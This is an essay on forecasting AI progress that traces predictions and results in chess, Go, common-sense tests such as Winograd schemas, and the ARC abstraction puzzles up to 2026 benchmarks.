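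In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program devoted only to chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might reply to an invitation to play, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry" (quoted in Davis, *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*). The psychologist and chess player Eliot Hearst had persuaded him. Hearst argued that experts recognise kinds of position at a glance, and that programs would need the same grasp of abstract patterns to match them.

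In 1984, a conference panel still could not agree whether a computer would ever beat the best human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Yet Ken Thompson had already estimated that a program looking 12 or 13 half-moves ahead would be world class. Kurzweil similarly explains in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) that he worked out how far ahead a champion had to look, compared this with the speed of special-purpose chess machines, and forecast a computer victory in 1998. He later wrote that when he published the forecast in 1990, the leading program was rated 2,400 and the human champion 2,800. By the rule above, closing that 400-point gap would take about five doublings, a modest number for eight years.

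IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. It had 480 chess chips and examined 200 million positions a second on average. Speed wasn't its only strength. Hot Chips conference slides on the machine show that its designers aimed to include every evaluation rule in the chess books, and Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2002), who built it, also credit a database of grandmaster games and a method for searching critical lines more deeply. One short match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that the highest machine rating on a Swedish list passed the highest human rating only in 2006. Kurzweil's predicted date was a year late for the match and eight years early by the stricter standard of ratings, but by either measure he was much closer than those who had argued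 from concepts.

### Why the same method failed at Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board to surround territory. After each player has moved once, there are 400 possible positions in chess and about 130,000 in Go, so Go's search tree becomes unmanageable almost immediately.

Evaluating positions was at least as great an obstacle. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, all stones are worth the same, and whether a group survives may depend on a fight many moves later. Without a usable evaluation function, searching a little deeper only gave a Go program more positions it could not assess.

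At the end of 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the leading Go program played three strong young players in Taiwan. Each gave it a handicap of 11 stones, an enormous head start, and one still won. The astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that year that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* reports that faster processors had little effect on playing strength from about 2000 to 2006. Based on the evidence from those years, Go looked like a bottleneck.

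A new kind of search removed it in 2006. Instead of scoring an unfinished position, the program plays many games from there to the end with largely random moves, then counts how many it wins. A finished game of Go is easy to score. A rule called UCT decides which moves deserve more of these trial games, by choosing the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

Here n is the number of trials of that move so far, w is the number of wins among them, N is the number of trials from the current position, and c is a constant. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Extra computing power now allowed more trials and therefore better estimates, and programmers could easily spread the trials over many processors.

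From late 2014, programmers added neural networks to Go programs. AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. The second network provided the good evaluation function that earlier programs had lacked. AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing itself. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, 4–1 in March 2016.

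### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Many reports said AlphaGo's victory came a decade earlier than expected. Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, traces this view to people such as Rémi Coulom, who designed the strong Go program Crazy Stone, but knows of no rigorous survey of experts. Michael Bowling, who had built a program that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita simply extended the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was one year too early.

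The jump also looks smaller given how much hardware AlphaGo used. It ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan Hui. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, although one from Facebook used 64 graphics chips. In DeepMind's tests, changing only the hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. With a single graphics chip, AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs.

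Neil Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs since 1990 had gained 246 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as in chess. But computing power explained only 49% of the variation, and individual results typically fell about 400 points from the trend line, compared with 180 in chess. That much scatter could hide a sizeable jump. The evidence suggests that AlphaGo roughly continued the trend once computing power is taken into account, and does not support the claim of a ten-year leap. DeepMind's networks improved AlphaGo's play, but they were of little use without the hardware. Brundage doubts that the same algorithms could have produced a superhuman player ten or twenty years earlier.

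### How far to trust a measured slope

Chess supports the idea that a trend deserves trust once somebody has measured how performance depends on input. But chess was an unusually favourable case. Programs relied on the same basic search for forty years, so the old measurements stayed relevant, and the goal was to match the champion's rating, which was on the same scale used to measure the programs' progress.

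A careful forecaster in 2005 would have found that Go programs improved little with more computing power, extended that trend and predicted a long stall, just before the UCT search algorithm made additional computing useful again. Such a measurement describes the methods in use at the time. It is good evidence that more hardware won't make those methods succeed, but poor evidence about how long the stall will last.

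### Playing well without general intelligence

Deep Blue could only produce excellent chess moves and could not discuss poetry. Davis, writing after Kasparov beat it in a 1996 match, observed that it could not even say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. He took Kasparov's victory as proof that Hofstadter was right about the power of stepping back from a problem, and added that the point would hold even if the next machine won.

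That defence is half right. Hofstadter had claimed that intelligence involves abstraction and that championship chess requires it. Deep Blue refuted only the second claim, as he later admitted. In a remark quoted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said that Deep Blue's play tells us nothing "about how we play chess". This is a reasonable view of what chess machines taught psychology. But if sceptics decide after each success that the task was mechanical all along, no result could count against them. Forecasters of general AI have the opposite problem, because the rating curve that predicted Deep Blue so well contained no information about any other ability.

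### "The Bitter Lesson" and a reply

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which helps for a while and then holds the system back, until somebody overtakes them with search and learning on a much larger scale. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

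The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that human ingenuity has moved into designing the network, choosing the training method and preparing the data. Networks that recognise images, for example, owe much of their success to people building in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Brooks also complains that Sutton ignores the cost of all this computing at a time when Moore's law is slowing.

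Chess and Go give some support to both Sutton and Brooks. Deep Blue contained a lot of chess knowledge, so it is a less pure example than Sutton suggests. AlphaGo used human games and some hand-written features, but its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from self-play alone (World Economic Forum, 2017) and became much stronger, which fits Sutton's pattern exactly. DeepMind's researchers still had to work out how to combine AlphaGo's two networks into one, which is the sort of ingenuity Brooks had in mind.

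Neither essay is a controlled test. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) says that people have conducted most of this debate "by assertion and isolated demonstration". Sutton's rule also gives no dates. A Go programmer who followed it in 2000 would have looked for a method that could use more computing, but would not have known that the search would take six years. Such a method was also unusually easy to exploit in Go, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine who won each one.

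## Common sense

Early sceptics expected AI to fail at understanding everyday remarks because they thought computers lacked common sense, the ordinary knowledge of objects and people that adults use without noticing. There are no rules for deciding whether a program has understood such a remark, as there are for deciding who has won a game of chess or Go.

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, had already made common sense a goal for programmers. In 1959 he proposed that a program has common sense if it works out for itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what it knows and what people tell it. In one of his examples, a man at his desk at home wants to go to the airport. A program that knows his car is also at home should conclude that he must walk to the car and then drive. By this definition, common sense requires knowledge and a way of drawing conclusions from it, and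 a year later a critic argued that computers would get neither.

### "The box was in the pen"

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian into English. The system had only 250 words and six grammar rules, but Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* reports that the demonstration raised hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, thought one short sentence was enough to show why those hopes were mistaken.

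In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) considered how a computer would translate "The box was in the pen" in a story about a boy called John who has finally found his toy box. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose between two words. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make this choice, except through a special rule that would fail on the next example.

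Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research, suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning in such cases by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for intelligent readers. Even a whole book may never mention the relative sizes of pens and toy boxes, because its readers already know them. Neighbouring words can also mislead. A program that takes "inkstand" as a sign that "pen" means the writing tool will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

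Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. It would also need to reason, because people know far more than they could have stored. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

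Bar-Hillel also explained why progress looked better than it was. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings. If a program settles the meaning of sixteen words and leaves three options for each of the other four, only 81 renderings remain, and the job seems almost finished. He expected the remaining words to take many times the effort already spent, and a few per cent to stay unresolved however much effort was made. He recommended that people edit what the machines produced.

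This was a claim about a bottleneck, a missing ability that better hardware would not supply. Bar-Hillel (1962) made that explicit two years later, writing that despite all the progress in hardware, programming and linguistics, the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators".

### Why early success may not be a first step

Hubert Dreyfus extended the argument to the whole of AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), where he reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He found that most of these fields had quick success on simple tasks and then stalled. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation over ten years, and researchers had mostly learned how complicated language is.

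The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus answered with an early version of the comparison between climbing a tree and reaching the moon, in which a man, not a monkey, climbs the tree. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012), he credited Bar-Hillel with the underlying point that people who call an early success a first step are already assuming that a successful last step will follow.

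Dreyfus argued that AI's early successes were not progress toward everyday intelligence, which he thought was out of reach, and he based his argument on Bar-Hillel's remark about the infinity of facts. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have quarrelled with the owner, and either fact could decide the race. A program that checks every fact that might matter never finishes, while one that works from a fixed list will sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus thought people avoid this dilemma by keeping such possibilities at the edge of awareness without examining them one by one. He concluded that everyday activities, including the translation of natural language, were "totally intractable" for digital computers.

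AI researchers were not impressed. In a rebuttal, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968), the mathematician Seymour Papert made fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. But the dilemma about relevant facts was a serious problem for anyone who planned to write the facts down.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat planned to do that. In the 1970s and early 1980s, he had written programs that made discoveries by following rules of thumb, but they stopped finding anything new once they had exhausted the rules he gave them. He decided that they needed common sense and that people would have to supply it. In 1984 he started Cyc, which was close to a plan for building the program McCarthy had defined. Its staff wrote everyday knowledge as statements in formal logic, from which a program could derive consequences. The obituary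 *Douglas B. Lenat* gives two examples of what they had to spell out: a person can't be in two places at the same time, and a coffee cup should have its open end up while someone drinks from it. Given the first rule and the fact that Anna is in Paris, the program can deduce that she is not in London.

According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), which quotes the writer Yuxi Liu, Lenat planned to hand-write only enough knowledge to prime a "knowledge pump", after which Cyc would learn by reading ordinary text and doing its own experiments. In 1986 he estimated the work would take at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. By the time he died in 2023, his staff had spent about 2,000 person-years and written more than 25 million rules. Liu, in *Cyc*, puts the final count at 30 million and the cost at $200 million, and finds no evidence that the result has general intelligence.

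Lenat's project took about as many person-years as he had expected and produced fifty to a hundred times as many rules as he had estimated, but the system still had not gained the ability to read. Like a forecast from computing power, his plan assumed that a new ability would appear once an input, in this case the number of rules, reached a certain amount. He had to guess that amount because nobody had measured how the ability to read improves as rules accumulate.

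Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* names the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic as Cyc customers, which wanted help with tasks such as detecting insider trading and tidying databases. Liu complains that the company's secrecy made its larger claims hard to check. Near the end of his life, Lenat proposed attaching a system like Cyc to language models to make them more trustworthy. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus defended the aim, though not the product, and wrote that what Lenat tried to do "still must be done".

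### The Winograd Schema Challenge

People had argued about common sense in AI for fifty years without agreeing on a test. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed one in 2010 and named it after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped to create or run the test, tell its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

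A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two. In the standard example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Replacing "large" with "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The two sentences have the same structure, so a reader can't use grammar to tell what "it" refers to. The reader has to know that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small.

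The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the nearest noun" will be right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. People score a little over 90%. Levesque also excluded pairs that could be solved by word association. A sentence about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast" would not qualify, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

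Good schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the original collection, managed three an hour, and the version that most researchers used contained 273 sentences. For the first contest, held at an AI conference in 2016, the organisers therefore began with 60 simpler pronoun problems, most of them from existing texts. To be eligible for a $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% on this round and on a second round of true Winograd schemas. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, reports scores between 32% and 48% for the six programs. Two of them reached 58% after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input. No program qualified for the second round. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but the 2016 contest was the only one that took place. Commonsense Reasoning, the group behind it, later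 announced that the sponsor had withdrawn and the prize was no longer available.

Most of the contestants used hand-written knowledge that covered the published examples, and their programs did no better than chance on new ones. Kocijan and colleagues describe a study by Arpit Sharma that helps explain why. Sharma's reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when a person translated each sentence into logic and supplied the relevant background facts, but fewer than half when software did the translation. The difficulty was in translating ordinary language into the right logical statements, which Cyc also had to do before it could learn by reading.

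### From chance to 90% in two years

Language models avoided the translation step. A language model learns from large amounts of text to estimate how probable a sequence of words is. To solve a schema, the model can replace "it" with each noun in turn and choose the more probable sentence. Kocijan and colleagues collected the results on the 273 sentences.

| Year | System | Correct |
|---|---|---|
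| 2017 | Neural network trained mainly on pairs of causes and effects | 53% |
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | 57% |
| 2018 | Purpose-built language models | 64% |
| 2019 | OpenAI's GPT-2 | 71% |
| May 2019 | Google's BERT, with extra training on pronoun problems | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, with extra training on a large set of similar puzzles | 90% |
| 2020 | OpenAI's GPT-3, with no such extra training | 88% |

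Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he produced the May 2019 result. In 2011 the computer scientist Ed Hovy had told one of the organisers that this was just the sort of problem a smart graduate student would crack. A forecaster who extrapolated from the results between 2011 and 2016 would have predicted a long stall, as with Go before 2006, and would have been wrong within three years.

### Had the programs acquired common sense?

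Hofstadter had been wrong about chess, but his argument about the contest was better. In a February 2011 email to Davis, he predicted that it would lead to "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" that solved the puzzles without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right.

Some of the puzzles contained shortcuts. In one, a tree has crashed through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. People repair roofs and remove trees, so word associations alone are enough to find the answer. Other researchers found 37 such sentences among the 273. But a program that solved all 37 and guessed the rest would score only about 57%, so obvious associations cannot account for a score of 90%, though subtler ones might. Yanai Elazar and colleagues attributed high scores to lenient scoring, leftover patterns in the puzzles and answers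 that had leaked into the training text. Performance dropped significantly once they corrected for these. They studied only models with extra training on such puzzles, so their result does not apply to GPT-3's score of 88%.

In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) tried to remove the subtler patterns automatically. They paid online workers to write tens of thousands of puzzles and kept those that other workers found clear. They used a language model to turn each puzzle into a list of numbers, trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists, and tested each classifier on the puzzles outside its sample. A puzzle became a candidate for removal if more than three-quarters of the classifiers' answers to it were right, because a superficial pattern was probably giving away the answer. They removed up to 500 puzzles at a time and repeated the process until few candidates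 remained.

One rejected puzzle described a monkey that loved balls and ignored blocks because "he found them exciting". A program can solve it just by matching the positive words "exciting" and "loved". About 12,000 puzzles remained. People got 94% right, and the best model got 79%. After training on WinoGrande, however, the same model scored 90% on the original schemas.

That gap lasted less than two years. By 2021 a model with extra training on WinoGrande and other common-sense tests had reached 91%. Kocijan and colleagues point out that the filter had let through some poor puzzles. In one, the doctor finds that Justin has bipolar disorder and Robert has anxiety, and the program must identify which of them had terrible nerves. When researchers also tested for reasons, models that chose the right noun often could not pick the correct explanation from a list, at least up to 2022.

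Kocijan and colleagues conclude that a task can require common sense of people without requiring it of machines. They also doubt that any large set of short questions of a single type can test common sense adequately. Both points are sound. They go further when they write that learning to solve the trophy sentence "is not even guaranteed to be progress" towards solving the larger problem. This is the same objection as Dreyfus's tree analogy, and it is true of any result short of the goal. It is less persuasive here because the same models have also improved on other everyday tasks.

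### What more text and computing changed

The size of a model clearly mattered. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists WinoGrande scores for Meta's Llama 2 models, which share a design and training data but differ in size. The version with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training) got 69% right, and the version with 70 billion got 80%. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 87.5% after seeing only a few examples. By the test set out at the start of this report, these scores refute the claim that more computation does nothing for this ability. But more computation would not have been enough without a new method. Neural networks that did not begin as language models scored between 53% and 62% on the full set of original schemas. The new method was to train a general model on a huge body of text, which would have been impractical on 1990s hardware.

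Bar-Hillel was therefore right about the hand-written encyclopedia but wrong to conclude that a machine could not get the knowledge in another way. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey containing his argument, criticizes the "overestimation of statistics", yet statistics supplied the knowledge he thought was missing. He considered how the words around "pen" could help interpret that one sentence, but not what a machine might learn about pens and boxes from millions of other sentences whose writers took the sizes for granted. His warning about the last few per cent was more accurate, because the remaining errors have been slow to disappear.

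Dreyfus was also partly right. He had said that working through a list of possibly relevant facts would never succeed, and language models do not work that way. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's wish for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and a neural network is closer to that than the programs Dreyfus was attacking were. But he thought that working this way would need an entirely different kind of machine. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical process that handles information, but dismissed the idea as impossible in practice. Neural networks run on digital computers, and much of the change since 1965 has been in how much calculation is practical.

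### Easy questions in 2026

Researchers have since looked for other questions that people find easy and machines do not. A team at Google collected 544 of them for *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The tasks include counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture and following simple instructions about the letters in a sentence. The team started with questions that at least one of five leading models failed at least once in four tries, and wrote four close variants of each to form a family. They dropped a family if fewer than three of four people could solve its original question, and dropped many more with flaws such as ambiguous wording. They then cut one variant from each remaining family, leaving 136 families of four questions.

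The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. People averaged 91% on the original questions. Kelly and colleagues were more interested in consistency, so they also measured how often a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

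That model failed the same few questions nearly every time and was almost perfectly reliable on the rest. As a result, it got sixteen in a row much more often than the 70% expected if each try had an independent 2.2% chance of failure. Other models were more erratic. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right and half from questions it sometimes got right.

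No person took the test sixteen times, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. People are not perfectly consistent either, since all four solved the original question in only 86 of the 136 families, and the researchers attributed every miss to human error rather than a faulty question. The results still matter for anyone who wants to use a model unsupervised, because people and models tend to fail at different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but they easily counted objects and read text in pictures, which were among the models' weakest skills.

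Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, mostly because models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted. In another 8%, models answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, such as by giving the textbook answer to a riddle after someone had changed the key detail. This is a new form of the old word-association shortcut. Only four of the 136 families test common sense about the physical world, so the exam provides little evidence about the ability that McCarthy defined.

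Other tests of vision from the same autumn gave conflicting results on how serious the weakness is. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), the eight models first tested all failed the same 62% of the counting problems, and no model scored above 50% on visual reasoning, even after GPT-6 Astra was added. *HumanVQA* (2026) started from questions about pictures that at least 85% of people answered correctly. Of 518 such questions, there were only two that nine or more of eleven strong models got wrong. The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had failed, so their exam cannot measure how often models fail on ordinary pictures.

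AI may need more than better perception. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks by cause. Perception accounted for 53%, failure to infer something the picture implied but didn't show for 41%, and abstract reasoning for only 5%. The failures of inference are much closer to a lack of common sense in the old meaning than the failures of perception are.

Extra thinking time does little for perception. When Kelly and colleagues let Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, its consistency score rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and symbolic questions but by only three on visual ones. New models have made larger gains. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74% for consistency on the visual questions and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 31% to 62% between versions 5.1 and 5.2. These comparisons do not show how much of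 the improvement came from more training computation and how much from better methods, but they are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what such models can see.

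## Abstract concepts and the ARC puzzles

A program can correctly state that a toy box does not fit in a writing pen without having a general concept of one thing fitting inside another. People apply such concepts to objects they have never seen. In 2021 Mitchell doubted that neural networks could do the same. She wrote that they "learn shortcuts to correct answers on the training set" instead of the concepts their developers want to teach them, and then make mistakes in unfamiliar situations. In her view, nobody yet knew how to make a machine form general concepts from particular cases or draw analogies between them.

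### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell blames four fallacies for overconfident AI forecasts. One, which Dreyfus had attacked earlier, is the belief that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence.

Another mistake is to assume that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers like an adult and very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People misjudge this because they don't notice how much work their own perception involves. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that if a mental task takes a person less than a second, machines could probably do it then or soon. Mitchell thinks Ng vastly underestimated what happens in that second.

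Names can also mislead. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined the term "wishful mnemonic" for the habit of calling part of a program UNDERSTAND and then believing that it understands. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. When a model gets a high score on a "reading comprehension" dataset, news outlets report that computers read better than people.

The remaining fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions. One of her examples is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the largest networks were a few orders of magnitude smaller than the brain and that "the hardware people will fix that".

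For forecasting, the most important of these are the belief in a continuum and the misleading names, because both affect what a forecaster infers from a measured trend about the ability of interest. The mistake about easy tasks mostly affects the order in which people expect machines to master tasks. The argument that intelligence depends on a body weakens forecasts that start from the brain's computing capacity, as Kurzweil's does. It is a weaker objection to extrapolating from measured performance, because if a task does require a body, machines should fail at it when tested.

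### Intelligence as efficient learning

A fair test of Mitchell's claim needs problems that a machine cannot solve with shortcuts from its training data. Chollet (2019) had already proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a fixed task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned to, and could use the same ability to learn many other things, whereas a chess program may owe its skill entirely to its programmers. This gave sceptics a principled reason to discount Deep Blue that they could state before the next machine won.

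Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He gives a long formula based on information theory, and also a schematic version. Each task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows at the start, and experience is the information it gains through practice. Generalization difficulty measures how much the task requires beyond what the system has seen in practice. Intelligence is the system's average efficiency at acquiring skill over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much each task matters. All else being equal, a system that reaches the same skill as another with half the combined priors and experience is twice as intelligent.

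His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that he kept private. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. The rules use only ideas that some psychologists consider innate, such as objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry, and the puzzles require no language. Every puzzle is different, so memorising old answers should not help.

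One puzzle in Chollet's paper asks the solver to complete a symmetrical pattern. Here is a miniature puzzle of the same kind, with letters for colours and dots for missing cells:

```
Example 1                 Example 2                 Puzzle

R B B R     R B B R       . . Y R     R Y Y R       G R . .
G Y Y G  →  G Y Y G       . . B Y  →  Y B B Y       B Y . .
G Y . .     G Y Y G       Y B B Y     Y B B Y       B Y Y B
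R B . .     R B B R       R Y Y R     R Y Y R       G R R G
```

In each finished grid, the left half mirrors the right and the top half mirrors the bottom, so the missing cells are R G in the first row and Y B in the second.

### Five years of low scores

Chollet expected a typical person to solve most of the puzzles without practice. *H-ARC* (LeGris and colleagues, 2024) later reported results from more than 1,700 people, who averaged 76% on the training puzzles and 64% on the harder public evaluation puzzles. Nearly every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

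Language models did far worse. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Epoch AI measured fivefold yearly growth in the computation used to train the leading models, which amounts to a several-hundredfold increase over those four years. Programs written specially for ARC did better, but they improved slowly too. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the record was 33% in early 2024.

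That June, Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes, to find out whether human-level AI needs new ideas. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% within six months. Then, on 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which scored 75.7% at about $20 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. With 172 times as much computing, o3 scored 87.5%, which would cost about $3,400 per puzzle at the same price per unit of computing. ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates for o3 roughly tenfold, after OpenAI published its prices for a similar model.

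### Why the flat line was misleading

The flat scores showed that making models larger did not help them solve the puzzles when they answered immediately. Hardly anyone had tried letting a model spend more computing on each answer, so the scores were not evidence of what would happen if they did.

In *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, published in June 2024, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 short programs per puzzle, tested them on the puzzle's examples, and used those that worked best to produce an answer. This method solved half of the public evaluation puzzles. When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved about one in twenty of the hidden puzzles. The leading competition teams instead adjusted a model's parameters on each puzzle's examples before it answered. OpenAI trained o3 to search through lines of reasoning, and also included most of the public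 training puzzles in its training data. The rules allowed training on these puzzles, but it makes o3 harder to compare with earlier models.

The scoring probably hid some progress as well. A puzzle counts as solved only if every cell is right, and a typical grid has about 90 cells. If a model got each cell right 97% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve 6% of puzzles. At 99.7% it would solve 76%. Real errors are not independent, since a model with the wrong rule gets many cells wrong at once, so the true effect is smaller, but an all-or-nothing score can still stay near zero while the model's ability improves.

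As with Go before 2006, extending the flat line predicted only how the existing method would perform. The bottleneck argument was correct about that method, but a new method ended the stall. The new method needed a lot of computing to achieve much, though here too the returns diminished. Using 172 times as much computing raised o3's score by 12 percentage points, or about five points for each tenfold increase.

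### ARC-AGI-2

ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025 and renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1. Many of the new puzzles combine several rules, or make a rule depend on context, so trying large numbers of simple programs is less likely to work. For each puzzle, at least two people had found the solution within two attempts, although the average person solved only about 60% of the puzzles. Language models that answered directly scored 0%, and the reasoning models available at the time scored in single digits.

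By the end of 2025 the best competition entry had reached 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Systems that cost more to run did much better. The company Poetiq built software that makes a language model repeatedly check and revise its answers, and this system reached a verified score of 54% on 5 December, according to IntuitionLabs. Within three weeks Poetiq had switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and reached 75% on the public puzzles, for less than $8 per puzzle (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025).

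In the 2026 competition, four teams passed the 85% target on the hidden puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. Entries run offline, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives a computing limit of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each. Two years after o3, a program solved harder puzzles more reliably for about a fiftieth of the original cost estimate.

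No single discovery explains the improvement. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 87% on the public leaderboard. It fit a freely available model with 176 billion parameters onto four modest graphics chips, had several copies write and test programs for each puzzle, and revised their answers in another step. Frieder credits many such complementary choices. This supports the trend forecasters' reply to the bottleneck argument, which is that many small ideas can add up to steady progress.

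### ARC-AGI-3

Since March 2026, ARC Prize has also tested models on small video games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but gets no rules or stated goal. It has to explore, work out the goal, and then reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the games, explains that the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people need on their first try. A model that finishes a level with many wasted actions therefore gets a low score.

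The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July, according to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, raises the possibility that the low scores will become "a footnote once AI models develop a better memory".

Part of the problem was memory. The official setup let a model keep notes between moves but discarded the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning, and condensing it when it grew too long, tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. With these changes, Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official setup. Zeng and colleagues built software that makes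 a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Anthropic's models, this scored 99% on the public games. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% with a different system built around the model.

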